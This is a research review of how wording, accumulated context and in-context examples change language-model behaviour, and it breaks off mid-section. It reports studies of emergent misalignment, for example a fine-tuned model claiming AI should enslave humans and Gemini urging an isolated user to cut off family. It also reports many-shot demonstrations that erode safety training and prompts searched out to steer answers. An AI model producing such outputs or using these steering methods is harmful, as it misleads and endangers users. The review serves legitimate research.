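| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, four open-weight models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models | Questions with the same verdict on all 12 templates |
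|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

Part of the improvement comes from adding three commercial models. These scored well above the open-weight models on ARC, so changing the template was unlikely to move them from the top. Among the four open-weight models alone, the rankings on GPQA still agreed only moderately.

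Carefully written scoring rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer recognised equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.959 against 0.965).

The human check supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hua and colleagues draw. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same verdict with every template, while the other 27% were judged right with some templates and wrong with others. Average accuracy can hide these changes, because the score stays the same if a new template makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. But a user who asks only one question can still get a wrong answer because of the template.

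The risk from a single rewording is also lower than 27%, since each question had 12 chances to produce a different verdict. If each template independently gave an unusual verdict 2.6% of the time, about 27% of questions would have at least one. In practice, the verdict probably changes often for a few borderline questions and never for most.

The criticism applies only partly to Brittlebench. Its multiple-choice tests let the model write freely, then extract the letter it places between answer tags. This avoids log-likelihood scoring but penalises a model that omits the tags. With demonstrations and added quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, so the software must have failed to read many of its answers. A judge might have accepted some of them.

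Whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure depends on whether a person or a program reads it. A person can find the letter in an untidy reply, but a program that requires a tag will reject it. When a program reads the reply, sensitivity to format is a real fault of the system even if the model chose the right answer. Rescoring the same responses with a judge that ignores format would show how much of the loss comes from formatting.

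The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found paraphrases fairly harmless, except for GPT-5 in Brittlebench. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or padding, which caused most of the harm in Brittlebench. Both studies used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewording may make a question easier by putting it in more standard language, so these results may not extend to paraphrases written by people. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a wider range of rewrites, including legal, academic and casual registers, but a model writes those too.

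### Model judges are sensitive too

A model used as a judge is also given a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges on 880 items. The judges decided whether a statement was factually correct, which of two passages was more relevant to a query, and which of two responses was better. They also rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Each item had two instructions that asked for the same judgment in different words. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request to answer yes or no.

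Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each instruction. This separates the effect of wording from the judge's own inconsistency:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between the two wordings} - \text{agreement between identical repeats}$$

Llama 3.3 70B gave the same coherence rating 99.2% of the time when given an identical prompt again, but only 77.2% of the time when the prompt was reworded, a drop of 22 percentage points. The average drop in agreement from rewording was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factuality, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance.

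Bellibatlu and colleagues treated effects under two points as too small to matter in practice. Several judges came from the same companies and probably shared training methods, so the researchers did not count them as independent evidence. After this adjustment, only the effects on coherence and factuality were clearly above the threshold. The five-point scale explains much of the coherence result, since most ratings that changed moved by a single point. When the researchers grouped the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low", the effect on coherence fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points.

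A judge that answers identical prompts inconsistently can seem more robust to rewording than it is, because its agreement with itself is already low and has less room to fall. The researchers therefore excluded results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable on average and Llama 4 Scout the least. Within the Qwen3 family, models with more weights were not consistently more stable. The study included no OpenAI models.

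It is hard to guarantee that two instructions mean the same thing. An earlier version of JudgeSense, since withdrawn, contained a template that reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent. The new version's instructions were checked automatically, but no independent rater assessed whether the 40 pairs were equivalent.

These results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had a much easier job because it only had to compare a response with the correct answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed the models' average scores on ARC by less than one point. The judges in JudgeSense had no correct answer to consult. Their sensitivity to wording is a bigger concern when a team uses a judge to rate essays, summaries or customer-service replies, which have no reference answer. If the average rating falls after the team changes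 the judge's instructions, the fall may have nothing to do with the quality of the text.

### A mathematical account of the cause

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain why equivalent prompts give different probabilities. They treat the part of the network after a given layer as a function that turns a hidden state $h$ into the log probability of a token $y$, such as the letter of the correct option. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function near $h_0$ by a straight line:

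$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $\nabla_h$ is the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each component of the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. So, as far as the approximation holds,

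$$\big|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

The right-hand side is the size of the gradient times the distance between the two internal states. If either is close to zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability.

The change in probability depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length, so it can be zero even when the bound is large. For a hidden state of only two numbers, the gradient might be (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If the new wording shifts the state by (3, 4), a distance of 5, the log probability changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the maximum the bound allows. This is a factor of about 12 in probability. A shift of (4, −3) is just as long but changes the log probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

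Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank through the layers, but too little to stop the bound from rising. The upward trend appeared in every model and dataset. They also trained an image classifier for comparison, and its middle layers brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They conclude that language models lack this clustering and instead push equivalent prompts apart.

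A weakness of that comparison is that the distance of 70 depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. The image classifier's vectors were all rescaled to length 1, so the distance between them reflected only direction. Two such vectors can't be more than 2 apart, so the 70 must come from vectors that weren't rescaled. Every component adds to the residual stream, so hidden states can grow longer from layer to layer, and the distance between them can grow even if their directions stay equally similar. The straight-line approximation is also least trustworthy when the states are far apart.

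Their other measurements fit the behavioural results better. In most cases, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Brittlebench likewise found that typos did far more harm than paraphrases to most models. Liu and Chu suggest that typos break familiar words into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. They report in their main text that changing the order of tokens moved the state further than replacing words with synonyms, but they report the opposite in their appendix.

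They also found that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did in nine of the 11 models. This is consistent with Opiełka and colleagues' finding that function vectors depend on format. But a template could explain much of the variation without changing the answer, for example by raising the logits of A, B, C and D equally.

To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, a form of activation patching. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC, the average difference in log probability between equivalent prompts was 2.49, again a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference shrank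 in every model and dataset.

This confirms that the difference between hidden states carries the effect of wording to the output. But some reduction was to be expected, because the intervention makes one run continue from the other's state, and replacing the state later leaves fewer layers in which the runs can diverge. The result doesn't explain why the states differ or which differences matter for the answer. The models were also very small. The largest had 4 billion weights, and several date from before instruction tuning became standard. The account describes prompt sensitivity clearly, but it can't yet predict which edit will change a particular answer in a current model.

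### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

The edits so far leave the request recognisable. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for system prompts that are unrelated to the task but still improve the results. For mathematics problems, for example, the prompt could not mention numbers, calculation or proofs. The search worked as follows:

1. A model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote 24 candidate system prompts, with encouragement to use settings such as sealed chambers and dim reading rooms.
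2. A filter rejected any that contained words from a list of forbidden terms.
3. The target model answered training questions with each remaining prompt, and the five most accurate prompts went forward.
4. The generator wrote 24 variations on those five, and the process repeated for three rounds.
5. The best candidates then competed on separate validation questions, and the winner faced the final test.

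The researchers compared the winners with seven general-purpose prompts, such as a request to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, a method that optimises the prompt for each task. The figures are average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
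| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The search did no better than the best ordinary prompt for the two smaller models, but it gained 8 and 13 points for the two larger ones. Each spurious prompt was the best of up to 96 candidates, and the general-purpose prompts had no comparable tuning, so PromptWizard is the fairer comparison. The spurious prompts beat it on average for three of the four models.

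The prompts included some useful instructions, to answer the question directly and to put the final line in a specified format. The generator was also instructed to write prompts that would "subtly induce a disciplined response style". To see how much the story mattered, the researchers replaced it with gibberish and kept only the words needed for the output format. The story added nothing on GPQA, where Qwen3.5 27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with a coherent spurious prompt, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose prompt. But on a set of murder mysteries, the smallest model scored close to chance with only the format instruction, and adding a role, a voice and other elements raised its accuracy.

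Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make models choose the first option regardless of the question. On GPQA, the resulting prompt made Qwen3.5 27B choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer. On OpenBookQA, the figures for Llama 3.2 1B were 81.5% and 35.2%. These prompts were more closely related to their goal than their name suggests, because the researchers told the generator what they wanted and offered hints such as "discard all alternatives that follow". Gibberish could not produce the same effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the hints.

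Other attempts at steering gave weaker results. A direct instruction made Qwen3.5 27B give a prime number as its answer to 65.7% of GSM8K problems, but a spurious prompt did so for only 15.4%. All four models gave prime numbers about 15% of the time with spurious prompts. The study doesn't report how often they do so with an ordinary prompt, so 15% may be little more than the usual rate.

Most of the prompts worked only for the model and task on which the search had found them. On GSM8K, OLMo 3 7B scored 89.7% with a prompt tuned for that benchmark and 14.2% with one tuned for medical questions, even though neither prompt mentioned mathematics. When the search used all seven benchmarks together, it found a single prompt that brought Qwen3.5 27B to an average of 73.3%. A developer who finds a strange but harmless-looking sentence in an old system prompt therefore can't tell by reading it whether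 it is safe to delete, and has to run the model with and without it on the tasks that matter.

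## How behaviour shifts as context accumulates

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour, and so can adding to it, even if the earlier text stays the same. This can happen when a developer appends more demonstrations, a user continues a conversation, or an agent reads one document after another. A short formula describes the change well for a series of consistent demonstrations, but the change is much less regular in conversations and long documents.

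### Why behaviour can stay flat and then change

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues start from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Suppose a model can answer either as its usual self or as a different persona. Their formula for the log-odds of the new behaviour after $N$ demonstrations is

$$\log o = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

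The starting value $b$ is strongly negative for behaviour that the model rarely shows. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further demonstration count for less than the one before. The term $am$ represents the effect of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states to encourage or discourage a behaviour. The strength of the steering is $m$, and $a$ is how much the log-odds respond to it. Without steering, $m$ is zero.

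An ideal Bayesian learner would add the same amount to the log-odds with each demonstration, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. Earlier experiments found that predictions improve more slowly, as a power of the amount of context, so the formula includes a power.

An invented example shows what this does to the probability. Let the log-odds start at −6 and grow with the square root of $N$, so that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$:

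| Demonstrations | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of the new behaviour | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The log-odds rise by 2 from each column to the next, but the first step adds less than two percentage points to the probability, while the step from 16 to 36 demonstrations adds 38. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the change is even more abrupt, and it switches at 36 demonstrations from always showing the old behaviour to always showing the new one.

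A short test could miss this. Someone who tried 50 prompts with four demonstrations each, and sampled one answer to each, would expect to see the new behaviour about once. Measuring the rate more carefully would not help much either. If the exponent were 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, the probability at four demonstrations would be 1.4% or 2.4% instead of 1.8%, a difference that is hard to detect in a test of ordinary size. Yet the two behaviours would become equally likely at 88 demonstrations with an exponent of 0.4 and at 20 with an exponent of 0.6.

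This crossover point is where the log-odds reach zero:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example it is 6² = 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers it to 4² = 16, and subtracting 2 raises it to 8² = 64.

### How well the formula predicts the crossover

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas that included psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each demonstration was a chat exchange in which the user asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the reply was the "yes" or "no" that fitted the persona. The fitting answer was "yes" for half the statements, so the model could not succeed by always agreeing.

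The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences for each of 25 numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128. They repeated this at 29 steering strengths and fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages per persona. To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest.

The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97, the same as for Gemma 2 9B and higher than the 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The formula also worked on financial news sentences with permuted sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96 for the probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same kind of curve but began to match the personas after only a few demonstrations. The same number of demonstrations may therefore change a larger model's behaviour but not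 a smaller one's.

These tests show less than the correlations may suggest. Fitting the constants required measurements of the same behaviour in the same model, at many numbers of demonstrations and several steering strengths. The researchers then used the fit to predict behaviour at a steering strength left out of the data. This did not test whether short prompts can predict behaviour on long ones, because the data for the other strengths already ran to 128 demonstrations. A correlation also shows only that predictions rise and fall with the measurements, so it could be high even if every predicted crossover came 20% too late.

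The formula fits averages better than raw results, so on an individual prompt the model may switch to the new behaviour earlier or later than predicted. The largest model tested had 70 billion weights, and all the tasks had two or three fixed answers. The paper reports no predictions of this switch for a frontier system, or for open-ended text, where a tester would first have to decide which replies count as the new behaviour. Long runs of examples can also weaken the effect of safety training, because they add evidence for behaviour that the training had made unlikely.

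### Interference from an earlier task

In ordinary use, a context rarely contains evidence for only one task, because material from a finished task stays in the prompt when the user starts another. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this leftover material in small transformers they had trained on numerical tasks. Each prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, then a quadratic query. They ran 1,000 batches for each combination of example counts.

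Without any linear examples, the models needed about three quadratic ones to answer almost perfectly. Each linear example placed before the quadratic ones tended to increase the error, except when there were very few quadratic examples, in which case a small number of linear ones could lower it slightly. Adding more quadratic examples reduced the error again, but with diminishing returns.

The order of training mattered too. Models trained first on linear and then only on quadratic functions recovered fastest from the switch, but they did much worse when the switch went the other way. Models trained on a random mixture of the two recovered least. None of the models had seen a task change in the middle of a training sequence. A language model may well cope better, because ordinary text often changes subject.

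In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it 1,000 random numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to numbers with a mean of 700. A model that averaged the whole prompt would still predict about 336 after a hundred new numbers. Llama's predictions quickly centred on the new mean, but they became much more spread out. The spread took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value.

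Earlier material can also interfere when it is relevant and correct. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues with Vicuna-13B, an early chat model. The model answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when eight stories shared one. Summarising the older stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting them stabilised accuracy. Vicuna is far behind current models, so the 75% figure is only of historical interest.

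### Changes in stated beliefs and actions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after giving them a task. "Belief" here means the position a model states. The researchers also recorded actions, such as a choice between tools that implied one position or the other, and used a model judge to interpret those actions.

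Some of the activities involved deliberate argument. Pairs of models discussed 30 safety-related requests and 30 moral dilemmas for ten rounds, either as a debate or with one model trying to persuade the other. In the rest, nobody tried to change the model's position. It read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or did its own web research, and then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed, first for stated positions and then for actions:

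| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
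| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Not all of GPT-5's large changes of position in debate are errors. The researchers chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. They report that Claude often refused and so was more likely to convince its opponent that a request might be harmful. Some of the changes therefore made GPT-5 more cautious. People may also reasonably change position when they hear a good argument.

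The reading results are more worrying for everyday use because the model's stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text without anyone asking it to reconsider them. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to 21.6% of the questions. That share rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones. The models mostly started out progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

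The changes in action are harder to attribute to the material. GPT-5's stated positions changed about eight times as often after reading as after web research, but its actions changed about equally often (10.1% and 9.9%). Gemini and Grok show a similar pattern. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, unrelated to what the model read. In the persuasion experiments, however, stated positions changed mainly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A test that stopped after two rounds, or only asked for opinions, would have missed part of the effect.

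Geng and colleagues tried to find out which sentences caused the change. They took six texts and ten survey questions and, for each question, replaced the 200 sentences closest to it in meaning with a placeholder. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after the conservative texts, with or without those sentences. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific facts. That is plausible, but a book can make the same point in far more than 200 sentences, and a similarity score may miss an argument that uses different words. Either way, developers face the same practical difficulty, because deleting the obviously relevant passages did not undo the change.

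A topic's familiarity may also matter. A 2026 study of seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, found that all of them were more susceptible to repeated false statements on obscure topics than on well-known ones, according to University of Arizona News. In the log-odds formula, a weakly held position starts closer to zero and needs less evidence to cross it.

### One request spread over several messages

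People often start with a vague request and add the details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects model performance. In one of its test problems, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then gives the price, the repair costs and the increase in value in later messages. A model that answers too early has to guess the missing facts, and its guess then becomes part of the context.

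The researchers split between 90 and 120 instructions for each of six tasks. They compared three ways of presenting them:

1. The original instruction in one message.
2. All the pieces in one message, as a list.
3. The pieces in separate messages, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and choosing which piece to reveal next.

The list shows whether rewording alone does any harm. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each form, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100 were typical of the stronger models:

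| Task | Original | Pieces in one message | Pieces in separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance with the list but lost 39% with separate messages. The loss is relative, so a score of 50 would fall to about 30. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, so the models did not run out of context space.

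Most of the loss came from bad runs getting worse. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score. When the pieces came separately, GPT-4.1's aptitude fell only from 82 to 71, but its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24, so its unreliability rose from 14 points to 47. On average across models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

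Always choosing the most probable token did not solve the problem and left a gap of about 30 points. Dividing requests into larger pieces did not solve it either. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, splitting a request into just two messages increased GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 points.

The researchers identify several causes: the models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, relied too much on their own earlier attempts and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. When the user restated every requirement in a final message and said that the earlier answers had been wrong, performance improved but stayed below that of a single complete request. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier conversation must have been interfering with the model's answer.

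A simulated user is a poor substitute for a real one, and it is unclear whether using one overstates or understates the losses. Real people change their minds, misunderstand replies and give up, which could make the losses larger. But they also notice and correct wrong assumptions, while the simulated user kept revealing pieces of the task. The scoring was lenient towards the split version, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation. All the tasks had answers that software could score, so the results may not apply to creative writing.

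### The effect of the model's own replies

A model's replies become context for its later ones, so a single bad reply could explain some of the difference between good and bad runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this by taking finished conversations from the same six tasks and replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write a new final answer.

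The average score for five models rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, but the edit had large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores for calling other software rose by 22.3 points, while scores for programming fell by 13.3. Earlier drafts are probably more useful when the model has to extend a program than when it has to fill in the details of a command.

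In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until the replacement had as many words as the original reply. This gained 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short version, so the improvement did not come from shortening the text.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had scored worse than the complete request. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of these conversations. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of all replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. A reply's distance from the end had almost no relation to its effect, so a rule such as "keep only the most recent replies" would not have picked out the harmful ones.

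These conversations were all relative failures, so some would have gone better on a second attempt even without an edit, which could make any edit look helpful. To check for this, Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B with and without each edit, and the edits still added 8.5 points on average. But when they repeated 60 of the strongest edits from the main experiment, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even with sampling turned off. An engineer who replaces a reply and gets a better answer therefore needs several runs to tell whether the original reply caused the problem.

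### What has improved in newer models

Laban's team has since repeated its test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li and colleagues included two newer models. When requests were split across separate messages, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. These figures are not comparable with the 33%, because they are point differences, not relative losses, and count only the final answer. Grok scored highest on complete requests but did not have the smallest loss, so a high score on ordinary benchmarks did not guarantee the best performance in conversation.

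Studies of more natural conversations also find that performance drops, but they are less able to isolate the cause. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score from a model judge fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, a patient's second question may be harder than the first. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked some correct reuse of information as unsupported.

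The most recent models show progress on social behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks replies for undesirable traits such as a flattering tone, first on opening messages and then throughout real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening messages to 11th in continued conversation, and Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th. Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra failed the fewest checks in continued conversation, at 20.1% and 24.0%. A single bad reply failed a check for the whole conversation, so longer conversations gave the models more opportunities to fail.

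Researchers disagree about whether the remaining loss reflects a lack of ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a breakdown in communication between user and model. They reduced the loss by adding a mediator that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Their view is supported by the high scores the same models achieved when they received all the pieces in one message. But recognising that a request is incomplete, and waiting or asking for the rest, is also an ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) suggests that models can learn it. Training a model on its own answers to complete requests largely closed the gap for this type of conversation.

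*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models lost accuracy when a question arrived in pieces, whether or not a search system supplied documents. Splitting the question also changed which documents the search retrieved. A product can therefore fail because the model received the wrong documents, even if it would have handled the conversation correctly with the right ones.

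### Uneven use of long contexts

A model may also overlook information because of its position in the context. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on long contexts, including the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*, which found that models were strongly sensitive to where the relevant information appeared. Laban and colleagues found similarly that, in much shorter conversations, models gave too much weight to the user's first and last messages and too little to those in between. A requirement that the user mentions once, halfway through, is therefore at particular risk of being overlooked.

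This need not conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that distance from the end hardly mattered. They measured the influence of the model's own replies, whereas the neglected middle messages contained the user's requirements. An unhelpful reply anywhere in the conversation can do harm if the model builds on it, but a requirement has no effect unless the model uses it.

Evidence suggests that stronger models use earlier information more consistently. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants that handle images and text keep using earlier evidence as the state of the conversation changes. By its measure, GPT-5 degraded by 3.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 11.8%, while the five open-weight models degraded by 43.1% to 100%. The two commercial models sometimes used a tool to fetch the evidence again, so their advantage doesn't come entirely from better use of what was already in the context.

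Larger context windows have made the question more important. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a personal blog's comparison of models that can read a million tokens, reports that the Gemini and GPT models in particular degrade noticeably at long lengths. That is weak evidence about any particular product, and a single score for each length would not reveal a weak spot in the middle. A tester looking for one has to keep the documents and the question the same and move only the decisive passage. If a model found a contract clause 96% of the time at the beginning or end but only 72% in the middle, its average over the three positions would still be 88%.

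## How narrow examples change unrelated behaviour

Examples in a context usually affect how a model handles the task or topic they cover, but in some models they also change behaviour on unrelated topics. After seeing eight examples of reckless advice on another subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. Failures like this are hard to foresee because a tester who asks only about the topic of the examples will miss them.

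### Emergent misalignment, with and without training

Researchers first saw the effect in fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. This effect, in which training on bad behaviour in one narrow area produces bad behaviour in many others, is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code.

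The cause is still disputed. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that the training strengthens internal features shared by many kinds of harmful behaviour, including one that other researchers labelled a "toxic persona". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a change in persona. They found that the closer a prompt was to the training examples in the original model's hidden states, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer. They also found that changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code and code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

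It was unclear at first whether examples in a prompt could do the same. A referee summarising Betley and colleagues' article wrote in its *Peer Review File* that the effect did not appear with in-context learning. Afonin and colleagues later produced the effect without changing any weights, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026). They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the effect stronger. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues object that this explanation leaves "context" too vague, because a model can follow a context by continuing the behaviour in it or by using the information in it, and the earlier prompts did not separate the two.

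### The same eight answers as demonstrations and as documents

Liu and colleagues took reckless advice about money and extreme sports from public datasets. For each subject, they drew ten separate sets of eight answers and gave each set to Gemini 3.1 Pro in two forms. In the first, each answer followed its original question, as a demonstration. In the second, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from reference documents, without the questions.

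The model then answered 64 questions from an established test of emergent misalignment. Some of these touched on money, health or physical risk, so the researchers also analysed the 35 that had no connection with such topics. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as judge and gave each answer an alignment score $a$ and a coherence score $h$, both from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if

$$h \ge 50 \quad \text{and} \quad a < 30$$

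Incoherent answers stayed in the total but did not count as misaligned.

| Subject of the advice | Questions | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Money | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

On the full test, the gap between demonstrations and documents was 30.0 percentage points for money and 31.6 for sports. Demonstrations did more harm in all ten sets for each subject. If the form made no difference, the chance that ten sets would all differ in the same direction is $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.2%. The size of the gap ranged from 11 to 41 points for money. Even with the model, subject and form fixed, the result depended a good deal on which eight answers the prompt contained.

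Two people then labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which form had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. By their count, 31.3% of answers were misaligned after demonstrations about money, and none were after documents on the same topic. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%. The judge missed about 15% of the answers that people considered misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest, so its errors can't explain the gap.

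The result also held for 35 new questions in four different layouts. The gaps were larger, between 51 and 68 points, because these questions came from tests designed to bring out undesirable traits.

### What makes a model continue the behaviour

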